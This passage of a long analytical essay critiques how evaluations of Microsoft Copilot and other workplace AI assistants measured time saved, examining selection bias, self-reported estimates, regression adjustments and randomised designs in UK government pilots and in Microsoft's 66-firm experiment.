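| Email | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 | 7:30 / 7:43 |

The summaries were better with Copilot and took less than a third of the time. The Excel work was slower and worse with Copilot, although diarists had reported saving an average of 0.6 hours on data analysis. Copilot users saved nearly eight minutes on the slide but produced much less accurate work, so a pilot measuring only time would record the slide task as a success.

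With two or three people in each group, one slow typist can change the result. DBT acknowledged this and advised readers to treat the tests with caution. But it concluded that the tests showed similar trends to the diaries, "suggesting bias had small impacts on time saving findings". The tests can't support that conclusion. By DBT's own account, the results for two of the four tasks conflicted with the diaries. The researchers also left out meeting summaries, which they could not stage in a one-hour session. Meeting summaries were the most common use in the diaries and account for roughly a quarter of the 24 minutes.

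The blind scoring is more valuable than the timings, because users cannot reliably grade work when they have missed its errors. In the diaries, 22% of respondents reported seeing false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43% reported seeing none. The rest were unsure, had not used the tool or left the question blank. These figures include only the errors that people noticed, and some interviewees admitted that they did not check every output, especially if nobody else would see it.

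### Time saved and work done

DBT reported that it "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". *Civil Service World*, a magazine for government officials, ran the story under the headline *Copilot: DBT trial finds time savings but no productivity improvement* (2025). The article kept DBT's wording, but the headline presented a lack of evidence for improvement as a finding that there was none.

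Productivity is output per hour of work, and DBT did not measure output. It had no figures on users' work before the pilot and no count of the briefings or contracts their teams completed. The evaluators said that productivity gains were "not a key aim" and that they had collected limited data on them. The main sign of no improvement came from six colleagues without Copilot, five in a focus group and one by email, who had not noticed any change in the people who had it. The study would almost certainly have missed a 5% rise or fall in output.

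There are still good reasons to keep the two quantities separate. Some of DBT's interviewees used the time they saved for policy work and strategic thinking. Others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch, and although rest has value, it does not produce more briefings. An official may also finish a draft an hour early and then wait the usual three days for approval, which leaves the department's output unchanged. A finance team that converts minutes saved into salary costs assumes that staff spend all of those minutes on useful work.

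The department's public summary, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), did not mention productivity. It gave the 72% satisfaction rate and the tasks on which Copilot saved time, and acknowledged that Copilot had not saved time on slides, images and scheduling. Readers who saw only the magazine's headline, by contrast, would have taken the productivity finding as proof that Copilot does not help.

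### Volunteers and randomly chosen users

DBT gave 30% of its licences to a random sample, which brought in people who would never have asked for one. Most pilots fail to do this. Part of the benefit was lost in the diaries, because only 18% of the 300 (about 54) came from the randomly chosen users and the other 246 or so came from volunteers. If DBT split its licences exactly 300 to 700, about 18% of the randomly chosen users returned a diary, compared with 35% of the volunteers.

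DBT tested this imbalance and found that chance could not plausibly explain it. It still weighted every diary equally, because the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. It concluded that respondents could be considered representative of the department, but added that unknown biases might remain.

The satisfaction result is mildly reassuring. If volunteers had praised Copilot only because they were already enthusiasts, the randomly chosen users, who had never asked for it, should have been noticeably less satisfied, and DBT found no sign of that. But about four in five of the randomly chosen users returned no diary, and someone with no interest in Copilot has little reason to fill in three spreadsheets about it. The 54 who did may be the ones who came to like it, so DBT may have compared volunteers only with other people who liked Copilot.

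The comparison was also imprecise. Of the respondents who rated their satisfaction, 89% were satisfied, which left volunteers little room to score higher. With so few diaries from randomly chosen users, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly ten percentage points either way, so a moderate gap could easily have gone undetected.

Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for time saved. DBT compared volunteers with randomly chosen users on satisfaction, willingness to recommend Copilot, hours of training and number of tasks recorded, but not on time saved. The average saving of 24 minutes could mean 24 minutes in both groups, or 27 for volunteers and 10 for the others, in which case a rollout to all staff would save less time per person than the trial average. Publishing the randomly chosen users' time savings separately would have been the most direct check on selection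 bias available in the cross-government trial, even with only 54 diaries.

DBT could also have used the random draw to form a comparison group from staff in the same directorates and grades who were not selected. The department could then have measured the effect of being offered the tool by asking both groups how long they had spent that week on tasks such as meeting notes and drafting. Instead, DBT used non-users only for the interviews and the observed tasks, and found them by asking diary respondents to name a colleague. DWP and HMRC included comparison groups in their own evaluations, and DWP built on both the GDS and the DBT reports.

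Selection also affects results among people who already have a licence. DBT found that users who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves Copilot were more satisfied than other users, whereas attending the department's own training made little difference. Self-led training may be more effective, as DBT said, but people who enjoy a tool also spend more time learning it, and the diaries can't distinguish between these explanations. GDS had the same problem when it found that users familiar with AI saved more time and concluded that departments needed better training and communication.

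The evaluation's best argument for a smaller purchase is that neurodiverse staff were more likely than other respondents to recommend Copilot. One interviewee with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". DBT ran several tests on different health conditions and used a lenient threshold, under which one test in ten will look significant by chance alone, so the result needs confirming. But the department could choose to give licences to this group, and a follow-up study among those staff would be cheap.

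### Asking people before they start

DBT collected no data from its Copilot users before its pilot began, whereas Australia's government surveyed participants at the start and end of its trial, which ran from January to June 2024. Participants had nominated themselves or been picked by their agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency received 1,556 responses to the first survey and 831 to the second, and 330 people completed both.

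In the first survey, taken before the trial, 73% of respondents were optimistic about Copilot and 66% were already familiar with generative AI. The agency concluded that participants probably viewed Copilot more favourably than the wider public service did. GDS could not make a similar check because it surveyed participants only at the end of its trial.

A survey taken before a trial does not replace a comparison group, and the Australian one recorded opinions rather than hours of work. The 330 people who answered both times were probably among the most committed participants.

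The time savings came from the survey at the end. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity*, those 330 people estimated that Copilot saved them 1.1 hours a day on summarising information, 1.0 on first drafts and 0.9 on meeting minutes. All the activities in the same table add up to more than five hours a day, an implausible total. The agency said the figures were probably an upper bound because they assume that staff do each task every day. DBT's diary avoided this problem by counting how often each task came up.

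The Australian survey did allow respondents to report that Copilot had added time, and between 3% and 7% did so for each activity, most often for slides. The agency also asked managers about their teams, and about 65% saw a positive effect on quality and efficiency, while DBT's six non-users had seen no improvement. Neither result measures output. The Australian managers were taking part in the trial themselves, so they may have shared their teams' enthusiasm, whereas the DBT group was tiny and had only watched from outside.

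For its next evaluation, DBT planned surveys before and after the trial of its own AI assistant, Redbox, which it had adapted from code written by a central government team. The first trial involved only 15 people, several from senior offices such as that of the Permanent Secretary, the department's top official. In *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT*, Laing (2024) presented the results mainly through quotations from satisfied users, but warned against assuming that AI saves time everywhere.

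*Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more careful plan for the larger trial that followed, from December 2024 to March 2025. Staff would answer a survey before and after getting access, and keep a diary for a week. The evaluators would then study people who had both Redbox and Copilot, to find out which tool suited which work. The Copilot study had no survey beforehand, so this plan fills that gap. Comparing the two tools can help a department choose between them, but it can't show whether either is better than having no AI tool, and staff who have tried both may well be keener on AI than most. The department was also assessing its own product, so a poor result would have reflected on its developers.

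DBT's successor published the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (Department for Business and Trade, 2026), on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. By then the department had renamed the tool DBT Assist and rebuilt it around specific jobs such as checking submissions to ministers. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) advised other departments to measure carefully before claiming efficiency gains, but their own evidence that the new version saved time was a quotation from one policy adviser.

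## Two departments, two comparison methods: nominated users at Work and Pensions, random licences at HMRC

DWP and HMRC each ran their own evaluation, with a safeguard that the cross-government trial lacked. DWP surveyed staff without Copilot as well as its users, and HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random. The strongest design combines a comparison group with random allocation, but DWP had only the comparison group, and HMRC appears from published accounts to have had only the random allocation.

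### Who DWP compared with whom

In February 2025 DWP surveyed all 3,549 of its licence holders, who were volunteers and nominees in corporate jobs, and 1,716 answered (48%). In March it invited 9,300 staff without a licence to a second survey, and 2,535 answered (27%). It chose the 9,300 at random within business areas and grades, in proportions close to those of the licence holders.

This made the two groups similar in grade, directorate and job, but not in their attitude to AI. DWP measured the differences with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a very strong one. It was 0.11 for grade and 0.16 for job role, but 0.34 for prior experience with AI and 0.48 for initial interest in Copilot.

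DWP had no baseline from before the licences went out, so it couldn't check whether future users were already happier or faster than their colleagues. Instead it used regression, a statistical method that adjusts a comparison for measured differences between the groups. The table shows the estimated differences between users and non-users as DWP added more adjustments. The last two columns are in points on seven-point scales.

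| Adjusted for | Time, minutes | Job satisfaction | Satisfaction with quality of own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Directorate, grade, gender, age, job and health | 11 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus interest in AI | 19 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| The same, plus experience with AI tools | 19 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

DWP had chosen the last row as its main result before it collected any data. It had also listed eleven tests in advance and set a stricter significance threshold to account for their number. These precautions stop an evaluator from picking the most flattering of many results, but they don't correct for any differences between the groups at the start.

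The quality result is based on staff members' satisfaction with their own work, and nobody graded the work itself. DWP called both satisfaction effects "medium" by a common convention for Cohen's d, which is a difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. DWP's report doesn't include the standard deviations.

When a survey compares two groups, the non-response bias in the comparison is the users' bias minus the non-users' bias. Suppose that in both groups the people who answer are 0.3 points happier in their jobs than those who don't. At DWP's response rates, the users' average would be 0.16 points too high and the non-users' 0.22 points too high, so the gap between them would be about 0.06 points too small. If only the users had this pattern, the gap would be 0.16 points too large. DWP considered the second case a real possibility, since people with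 good experiences of Copilot may have been more willing to answer.

The comparison has also become less useful for a buyer. In April 2025, after the surveys, DWP gave all its staff a free version of Copilot that can search and write text but has no access to the department's own data. The choice is now between the paid and free versions, but the trial compared the paid version with having neither.

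### Nineteen minutes of what?

DWP's summary gives an average saving of 19 minutes per day across eight routine tasks. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported that staff "have saved 19 minutes per day on average", and most readers would take that as the total for the day. But DWP also estimated the saving on each task:

| Task | Estimated saving, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Searching for information or research | 26 |
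| Writing an email | 25 |
| Summarising information or research | 24 |
| Producing or editing written materials | 20 |
| Scheduling meetings | 19 |
| Checking own writing | 17 |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 9 |

The eight figures average 19 minutes and add up to 155, so the headline figure of 19 minutes is the average saving per task. It can't be a daily total, because the estimate for searching alone is 26 minutes. Taken at face value, DWP's estimates imply that Copilot saves each user more than two and a half hours a day.

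The same users' direct answers rule out an average saving of 155 minutes a day. Asked how much time Copilot saved them per day, 30% said more than an hour, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Even if everyone in the two lower bands saved the maximum for their band, the top 30% would each have to save about seven hours a day for the average to reach 155 minutes. Averaging the bands by the cross-government trial's method gives about 37 minutes.

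The trouble most likely comes from the question about time, which DWP's report doesn't include. The report defines the outcome as time saved in one place and time spent in another. People who have never had Copilot can't estimate how much time it saved them, so the non-users probably said how long they spent on each task. DWP suggests that people keen on AI may spend longer on some tasks anyway, and this explains its results only if the outcome is time spent.

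If users answered the same question, the design has an advantage over the earlier surveys, because a user who loses time checking Copilot's output will report more minutes. But a difference in workload can also look like a saving. A project manager who writes few emails spends less time on email than a private secretary, with or without Copilot. DWP notes that early adopters may have had more complex work than their colleagues.

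The pattern across tasks gives some reason to suspect this. If Copilot caused the estimated time savings, they should be largest on the tasks where people used it most. Yet meeting notes, among the most common uses of Copilot, show the smallest saving. Data analysis and coding show a saving of 15 minutes a day, although DWP's interviewees seldom used Copilot for data analysis. Scheduling shows a saving of 19 minutes a day, but the Department for Business and Trade's diaries showed none, even before any correction. The evidence is only suggestive, because DWP interviewed just 19 users.

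DWP also called its estimates a lower bound because it recorded each answer at the bottom of its band, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. This lowers each group's average, but not necessarily the difference between them. If the next band starts at 30 minutes, a task that drops from 31 minutes to 29 is recorded as saving 15 minutes.

In its limitations chapter, DWP presents the regression as a more conservative check on users' own estimates of time saved. But the regression also uses self-reported time, so it can't show whether people judge their time accurately.

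### How the adjustment works

Regression compares users with non-users who resemble them on the measured traits. In a hypothetical department, keen staff spend 60 minutes a day on emails without Copilot because they take more care over them, while everyone else spends 40. Copilot saves both groups 19 minutes a day. Keen staff make up 80% of users but 40% of non-users.

| Minutes a day on email | Keen staff | Others | Group average |
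|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 60 | 40 | 48 |
| Users | 41 | 21 | 37 |
| Difference | 19 | 19 | 11 |

Comparing the group averages gives a saving of only 11 minutes, because the users include more people who spend a long time on email. Comparing users with non-users who are similarly keen on AI gives the correct saving of 19 minutes. DWP gives the same explanation for why its own estimate jumped when it took interest in AI into account.

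With many traits at once there are too few exact matches, so analysts fit an equation such as

Y = a + τD + bX + e

where

- Y is the outcome, such as minutes spent on a task;
- D is 1 for people with a licence and 0 for people without;
- X is a measured trait, such as keenness, and b is the difference it makes to the outcome;
- τ is the estimated effect of the licence;
- a is a constant, and e is everything the equation leaves out.

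The estimate of τ is right only if nothing in e both affects the outcome and differs between users and non-users. DWP used seemingly unrelated regression, which fits the equations for several outcomes together, and thought this strengthened the analysis. But when every equation has the same controls and covers the same people, this method gives the same estimates as separate regressions, so it does not reduce selection bias.

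### Keenness remembered after months of use

A control variable should describe people as they were before they got the tool. DWP asked users in February 2025 how interested they had been when they first heard about Copilot, and by then some had been using it for more than four months. Someone who had come to like it might well remember being keen all along. The control for experience has a similar problem. DWP calls it "current experience with AI tools" in its list of models but prior experience in an appendix. If DWP measured current experience, some of that experience came from using Copilot.

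Changing the invented example shows how much error this can cause. Suppose Copilot saves everyone only 11 minutes, and 40% of both users and non-users were keen beforehand. The group averages are still 37 and 48 minutes, and this time the simple comparison is right. But by the time of the survey, another 40% of users like Copilot so much that they wrongly remember being keen from the start.

Many of the users who now call themselves keen never spent long on email. Keen users average 39 minutes and keen non-users 60, a difference of 21. Among the other staff, users average 11 minutes less than non-users. The adjusted saving, averaged over the users, is 19 minutes, but the true saving is 11. The group averages and the reported shares of keen staff are the same as in the first version.

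Many of DWP's users could still tell their earlier attitude from their present one. Half said they had been extremely interested in getting a licence at the start, while 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. DWP also listed the recall problem among its limitations. But the change from 11 minutes to 19 depends on this one control, and without a baseline we can't tell which figure is more accurate.

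DWP's conclusion describes its estimated effects as "consistent across model specifications". That is fair for the quality measure, which barely changed, but not for time. The 95% confidence interval for time was 9 to 14 minutes before controlling for interest and 17 to 22 minutes after, so the two intervals don't overlap.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

DWP accepted that it could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as motivation or workplace culture. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large such a difference would have to be to account for the result. DWP's report doesn't contain one, but its published figures are enough for a rough version.

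In a simple regression, the bias from a trait that the evaluators did not measure is

bias = g × d

where g is the difference the trait makes to the outcome, and d is how much more common the trait is among users than among non-users. Both apply after adjustment for everything that was measured. The whole estimated effect disappears if g × d is as large as the estimate.

Job satisfaction is the easiest case. Managers had a say in who got a licence, and they may have favoured people they got on well with, who were probably happier at work to begin with. Suppose 60% of users and 30% of non-users had a good relationship with their manager, a difference (d) of 0.3. To account for all of DWP's 0.56-point result, a good relationship would have to raise job satisfaction by about 1.9 points on a seven-point scale, which is a lot. If it raised satisfaction by one point, it would account for 0.3 points,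 about half the result.

Of the traits DWP measured, interest in AI and experience with it differed most between the groups, and adjusting for both lowered the satisfaction estimate by only 0.11 points. Even after adjusting for everything already in the model, an unmeasured trait would need five times that influence to remove the remaining 0.56 points. A single unmeasured trait is therefore fairly unlikely to explain the whole effect, though several moderate ones together might. This benchmark is imperfect because DWP measured interest after people had used Copilot. If Copilot made people both happier and more interested in AI, adjusting for interest removed some of the real effect, and 0.56 is too low.

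The time estimate is easier to overturn, because the hidden difference could simply be that users had less routine work than non-users in the same grade and job category. That difference would have to average 19 minutes per task to explain the whole estimate, or 11 if the control for remembered interest is left out. Differences that large on all eight tasks seem unlikely, but smaller ones would still inflate the estimate. A sensitivity analysis covers only differences between the groups, so it can't correct a badly worded question or an answer meant to protect a licence.

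### HMRC's random licences

HMRC addressed the selection of users, at least in its third phase of testing. The department randomly allocated 3,000 licences across its roles, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, a short item on a website about workplace software. Based on participants' own reports, and after adjusting for uneven use and survey-response bias, HMRC estimated that they saved 2–3% of their working week, or about 60 minutes a week (12 minutes a day) for a full-time employee.

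The staff who were not drawn for a licence could have served as a comparison group only if HMRC collected the same outcome from them, and neither available account reports that it did.

The accounts also disagree about how HMRC measured the saving. Office Watch credits HMRC with a "randomized cohort design and strict measurement standards" and calls the result carefully measured, while Collab365 Spaces calls it a self-reported estimate. A cohort is a group that researchers follow, so a random cohort could consist entirely of people with licences. In a comparison between groups, participants would report how long their work took and analysts would calculate the saving, but here the participants reported the saving themselves. HMRC most likely averaged the estimates of randomly chosen users and then corrected the average.

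HMRC did question some non-users, 46% of whom cited concerns about security and data privacy. Collab365 Spaces describes them as people who had not adopted Copilot, so they may have had licences but not used them. Their reasons for avoiding the tool are useful for planning training, but don't show how long the same work takes without it.

If this reading is right, HMRC removed one of the errors in the pilot formula and left another. Random allocation brings P − T, the bias from who joins, close to zero if few people turned the licence down. It has no effect on E, the error in users' own estimates, because a randomly chosen official can misjudge a saving as badly as an enthusiast. Trials that combine random allocation with telemetry avoid this second error for the activities that software can record.

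### Correcting for who answers

HMRC's other correction addressed R − P, the bias from who answers the survey. Neither account explains how HMRC made this correction, but a common method is weighting. It requires information about every licence holder, including those who didn't answer the survey. Usage records are well suited to this because they are closely related to the saving.

Suppose an organisation sorts its licence holders by how often they opened the tool, and then finds these results:

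| Recorded use | Share of licence holders | Share of survey respondents | Average reported saving, minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 30% | 60% | 120 |
| Occasional | 40% | 30% | 45 |
| None | 30% | 10% | 0 |

The simple average of the survey answers is about 86 minutes. Frequent users supplied 60% of the answers but hold only 30% of the licences, so each of their answers should have a weight of one half. Answers from occasional users get a weight of one and a third, and answers from people who never used the tool get a weight of three. The weighted average is 54 minutes.

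Weighting assumes that within each row, the people who answered save as much time as those who didn't. This is more plausible than assuming the same of all licence holders together, but it could still be wrong if frequent users who found the tool disappointing were less likely to reply. Weighting also doesn't correct errors in the answers themselves. If everyone's estimate is 50% too high, the true average is 36 minutes rather than 54.

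HMRC may have used a different method. "Uneven use" could refer to differences between people, as in this example, or to weeks in which the same person hardly used Copilot. Without the uncorrected average, readers also cannot tell how much the correction changed the average.

### Why HMRC's figure is low

HMRC's 12 minutes a day is less than half of the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial. The type of work may matter as much to this difference as random allocation and the corrections. On its page about the trial, Microsoft reports that tax workers saved 11 minutes a day, the least of any job function, while the top six functions each saved at least 30.

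Tax workers had already reported saving about 12 minutes a day in an earlier survey that didn't use HMRC's corrections. The comparison is rough, because many of HMRC's staff work in areas such as IT or policy, and Copilot changed over time. But it means HMRC's trial can't show how much selection inflated the cross-government average. To measure that, HMRC would have had to give some licences to volunteers and some at random in the same period, and then compare the two groups.

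### The trial and the roll-out

In October 2025 HMRC began to roll out 32,000 licences, with plans for 50,000 in 2026. According to *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025), the decision followed a pilot that projected a saving of two million hours a year. Horton doesn't say which pilot, and neither account of Phase III gives its dates, so it is unclear whether the results of the random trial arrived in time to inform the roll-out.

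If the projection of two million hours a year covers only the planned licences, it works out to about 11 minutes per working day for each of 50,000 people, or 17 minutes for each of 32,000. HMRC therefore seems to have planned on much less than the 26 minutes in the cross-government headline. Across 50,000 users, Phase III's hour a week would give 2.25 million hours a year, and the tax workers' 11 minutes a day would give 2.06 million. The second figure is closer to the projection, but both are too close to tell which pilot HMRC relied on.

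By April 2026 HMRC was rolling out 29,000 Copilot licences and preparing to switch on AI agents (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*). That is lower than October's figure of 32,000, perhaps because one figure counts licences bought and the other counts licences given to staff.

The roll-out also reached people differently from the random trial. Staff had to complete a 90-minute training session before they could use a licence, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. People with no interest in Copilot are less likely to complete the training, and staff who complete it will know the tool better. If the training filters out uninterested staff, the average licence holder in the roll-out may save more than the average participant in the random trial. A random sample of all staff could therefore understate the saving per licence for a department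 that licenses only the people who come forward.

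## Controlled field studies of assistants: Copilot at 66 firms and a chatbot aid in a call centre

HMRC chose its Copilot users at random but relied on the users' own estimates of the time they saved. An experiment at 66 large firms combined random allocation with telemetry, so it did not depend on such estimates. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 office workers between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random within each firm, got a Copilot licence for six months, and the other half kept their existing software.

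Licence holders could use Copilot for anything or ignore it. Microsoft's software logged how long people in both groups spent on email, in meetings and in Word, and how long their documents took to finish. The logs began several months before workers received licences, so the researchers could compare how much each worker changed. This removes much of the noise from some people getting more email than others. The logs didn't record the content of anyone's work.

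### Less email, the same meetings

The headline result in the 2026 version of the paper is that the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the experiment. They also worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of work people did.

The May 2025 version gives these estimates for the effect of being offered the tool, averaged over everyone who got a licence:

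| Outcome | Average before | Effect of being offered Copilot | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.65 | −1.29 | Yes |
| Email outside regular hours, hours a week | 2.19 | −0.30 | Yes |
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email, hours a week | 26.18 | +1.44 | Yes |
| Email conversations replied to, per week | 13.56 | −0.10 | No |
| Teams meetings, hours a week | 5.22 | +0.08 | No |
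| Time in Word, hours a week | 1.63 | +0.11 | No |
| Documents completed, per week | 0.76 | +0.03 | No |
| Hours from start to finish, all documents | 187 | −5 | No |
| Hours from start to finish, documents with co-authors | 288 | −42 | Yes |

The email saving is about 11% of the time people had spent on email, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.9 to 1.7 hours. People answered about as many conversations as before, so they don't seem to have saved the time by neglecting email.

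Much of the extra time without email overlaps with the time saved in Outlook. The researchers counted any block of at least half an hour in the working day with no Outlook activity, so spending less time in Outlook tends to create more such blocks. Adding the 1.44 hours to the 1.29 would count many of the same minutes twice.

Some of the null results are more conclusive than others. For meetings, the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to an extra ten minutes a week, so a substantial saving in meeting time is very unlikely, even though people used Copilot more in Teams than in Outlook or Word. For the time taken to finish a document, the interval runs from about 10% faster to 5% slower, so the effect could be in either direction. Over half of the participants weren't regular Word users, which left fewer people to base this estimate on.

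The 42 hours saved on co-authored documents are elapsed time, including nights and weekends, so the figure does not mean that anyone worked 42 hours less. These documents took an average of 12 days. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions faster document completion.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that email changed and meetings didn't because people can reorganise their own inboxes but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper covering 56 of the firms, found as many firms with significant falls in meeting time as with significant rises. It suggests that some teams responded to better meeting summaries by moving more work into meetings. That may be right, but a few firms would show significant changes in each direction by chance across 56 comparisons.

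The companion paper also reported a much smaller email saving of half an hour a week, but that figure counted only time spent reading.

### From the offer to the user

An organisation that plans to give everyone a licence should base its budget on the effect of being offered the tool. Comparing licence holders who used the tool with those who ignored it doesn't alone show how much it helps its users, because the two groups differed from the start. In this experiment, people who had spent more time in meetings before they got a licence went on to use Copilot more.

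The random draw allows a better calculation:

U = O ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

where

- U is the effect on users;
- O is the effect of being offered the tool;
- p₁ is the share of licence holders who use it;
- p₀ is the share of the comparison group who use it anyway.

Suppose 80 of 100 licence holders use Copilot, nobody in the comparison group does, and the licence holders save an average of 1.4 hours a week, or 140 hours a week in total. If the 20 who never open the tool save nothing, the other 80 save all 140 hours, which is 1.75 hours each.

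For this to work, a licence must have no effect on people who don't use it. Some firms offered introductory training, and if a session also taught people to manage their inboxes, a licence holder could save time without opening Copilot. The formula would wrongly credit that time to the users. The formula also assumes that getting a licence doesn't stop anyone from using Copilot who otherwise would have, which seems safe here.

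The estimate is also accurate only if giving one person a licence doesn't change the comparison group's work. If Copilot users sent their colleagues longer emails, the comparison group would spend more time reading them, and the measured saving would be too high. This effect was probably small, since only about one in eight of the median participant's close colleagues had a licence. Both groups could also use ChatGPT, so the experiment measures what Copilot added for people who already had access to other AI tools.

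### Why three hours became two

The estimated saving for users has changed twice since the paper first appeared, but the estimated effect of being offered the tool has stayed about the same.

| Version | Who counts as a user | Saving for users, hours a week | Effect of being offered the tool, hours a week | Implied difference in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Workers who used the tool" | 3 | 1.4 | 47% |
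| May 2025 | People who used it in more than half of the weeks | 3.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 2026 | The 80% of licence holders who used it, in the second half of the experiment | 2 | About 1.6, calculated from the other figures | 80% |

The drop is almost certainly due mainly to a change in the definition of a user. In May 2025 the researchers counted only people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, and their formula attributes the whole saving to them. The April figures also imply a fairly strict definition, because more than 90% of licence holders used Copilot at least once. The 2026 version divides a similar total saving among many more people, so the saving per user is smaller.

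The 1.6 hours in the last row is approximate because "two hours" is a rounded figure. Anything from 1.2 to 2 hours would fit, including the earlier estimates. The 2026 headline also covers only the second half of the experiment, which may explain part of the change.

The broader definition gives a more modest and more credible estimate. The formula assumes that anyone not counted as a user saved no time, but in the May version that group includes people who used Copilot in, say, ten weeks out of 26. Occasional users made up about 54% of licence holders. If each saved half an hour a week, the regular users saved about 2.8 hours each rather than 3.6.

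A finance team's estimate of the time saved depends more on which figure it uses than on which version it takes the figure from. On the May figures, the average licence holder saved about a quarter of an hour a day, so 1,000 licences would save about 1,300 hours a week. Regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, and multiplying that by all 1,000 licence holders gives 3,600 hours. Over a five-day week, 3.6 hours is 43 minutes a day, which happens to be the NHS's headline figure.

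ITPro's *Microsoft says workers should believe the hype with AI tools* reported the three-hour figure, and Microsoft's own web page for the paper by Dillon and colleagues still showed it in September 2026. This is probably due to neglect rather than reluctance to replace a flattering number with a lower one, because Microsoft also didn't update the page when the estimate rose to 3.6 hours.

### What random allocation left open

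The random draw made the two groups comparable within each firm, but it did not determine which firms took part. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, all of which were large and interested in adopting Copilot early. Like Opower's first utilities, they may differ from later adopters.

Even among these volunteers, use varied widely. The average licence holder used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use between individuals, while their industry explained less than 5%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management practices account for some of this, but they couldn't observe either. A buyer therefore can't predict its own use from the average or from a competitor's experience.

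Each firm also recruited its own participants. Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have picked people who were especially likely to be enthusiastic early adopters, which would make the results too favourable for a typical workforce. The experiment's rules could have had the opposite effect. A firm could buy up to 300 licences and had to allocate at least 50 at random, so it could hand out up to 250 as it liked. If it gave those to its keenest staff, the people left for the experiment would have been less keen than the firm's early adopters as a whole.

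The participants also spent a lot of time on email. Someone who spends four hours a week on it and saves the same 11% would gain less than half an hour a week.

Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft. The company reviewed the paper for privacy concerns, and the authors state that they had full discretion over the results. They published the null result for meetings and later lowered their headline figure, which counts in their favour. Random allocation and automatic records also leave less room for advocacy than a satisfaction survey. But researchers still have to choose the outcomes and define a user, and the difference between 3.6 hours and 2 hours shows how much such a choice can matter.

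The telemetry may also understate email work, because it measures time in Outlook and Copilot also has a separate chat window. Someone who asks for an inbox summary there is still dealing with email, but the log may show less time on it. Random allocation can't cancel out this error, because only licence holders can use that window.

As in the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation, minutes saved don't measure output. The logs also don't show whether a summary left out a customer's complaint. The number of replies is a partial check, but it counts a quick reply to a misread message the same as a good one.

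### Random users and chosen tasks

Microsoft ran a different kind of randomised trial for Security Copilot, an assistant that helps IT administrators with jobs such as setting security policies and finding out why a user can't sign in. The 182 participants worked in a simulated environment built for the experiment. Half had only the standard administration tools, and the other half also had Security Copilot.

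The random split makes this a fair test of the assistant on the simulated tasks. But the researchers chose those tasks, so the trial can't show how often similar ones come up in an administrator's week, or how much time the assistant would save in total that week. Microsoft's *Generative AI in Real World Workplaces* (2024) acknowledges that earlier laboratory studies of generative AI largely focused on tasks the researchers expected to suit it.

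In the 66-firm experiment, the gain in speed on documents was far smaller than in an earlier laboratory study of writing tasks. People in a laboratory are given a task and an AI tool, whereas people at work have to find out for themselves where the tool helps.

Simulations make it easier to judge quality, because researchers who set a task can decide beforehand what a correct answer looks like and mark everyone's work against it. The telemetry in the 66-firm experiment did not allow this. A pilot could use set tasks to check accuracy and records of ordinary work to estimate the total saving.

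### A measure of output in a call centre

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond came closer to measuring output in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They studied more than 5,000 customer support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a software company. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. According to the company's records, agents resolved about 15% more customer problems per hour on average with the assistant.

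Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most. In the 2023 version of the paper, they improved by 34%, compared with an average of 14%, and the chatbot had little effect on the most experienced and skilled agents. In the 2025 version, the strongest agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Problems resolved per hour is a much better measure than minutes saved, because it reflects how agents used the time they saved. The company tracked it for its own purposes, so it wasn't designed to suit the assistant. Few office jobs have a similar measure. A policy adviser may write only one important submission in a month, so counting submissions would be of little use.

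### How a gradual rollout provides a comparison

The company gave its agents the assistant in stages over several months, a method called a staggered rollout. Agents who were still waiting could therefore show what would have happened without it. Analysts of such rollouts usually compare how much each group changed rather than the groups' absolute levels.

In an invented call centre, Team A gets an assistant at the start of February and Team B gets it at the start of March. The assistant adds 0.2 resolved problems per hour in a team's first month and 0.4 from the second month, once people have learned to use it. Customers' questions also become a little easier from February onwards, which adds 0.1 for everyone.

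| Problems resolved per hour | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Team B | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

From January to February, Team A improves by 0.3 and Team B by 0.1. The difference of 0.2 is exactly the assistant's effect in the first month. The calculation removes both Team A's initial advantage in speed and the effect of the questions becoming easier.

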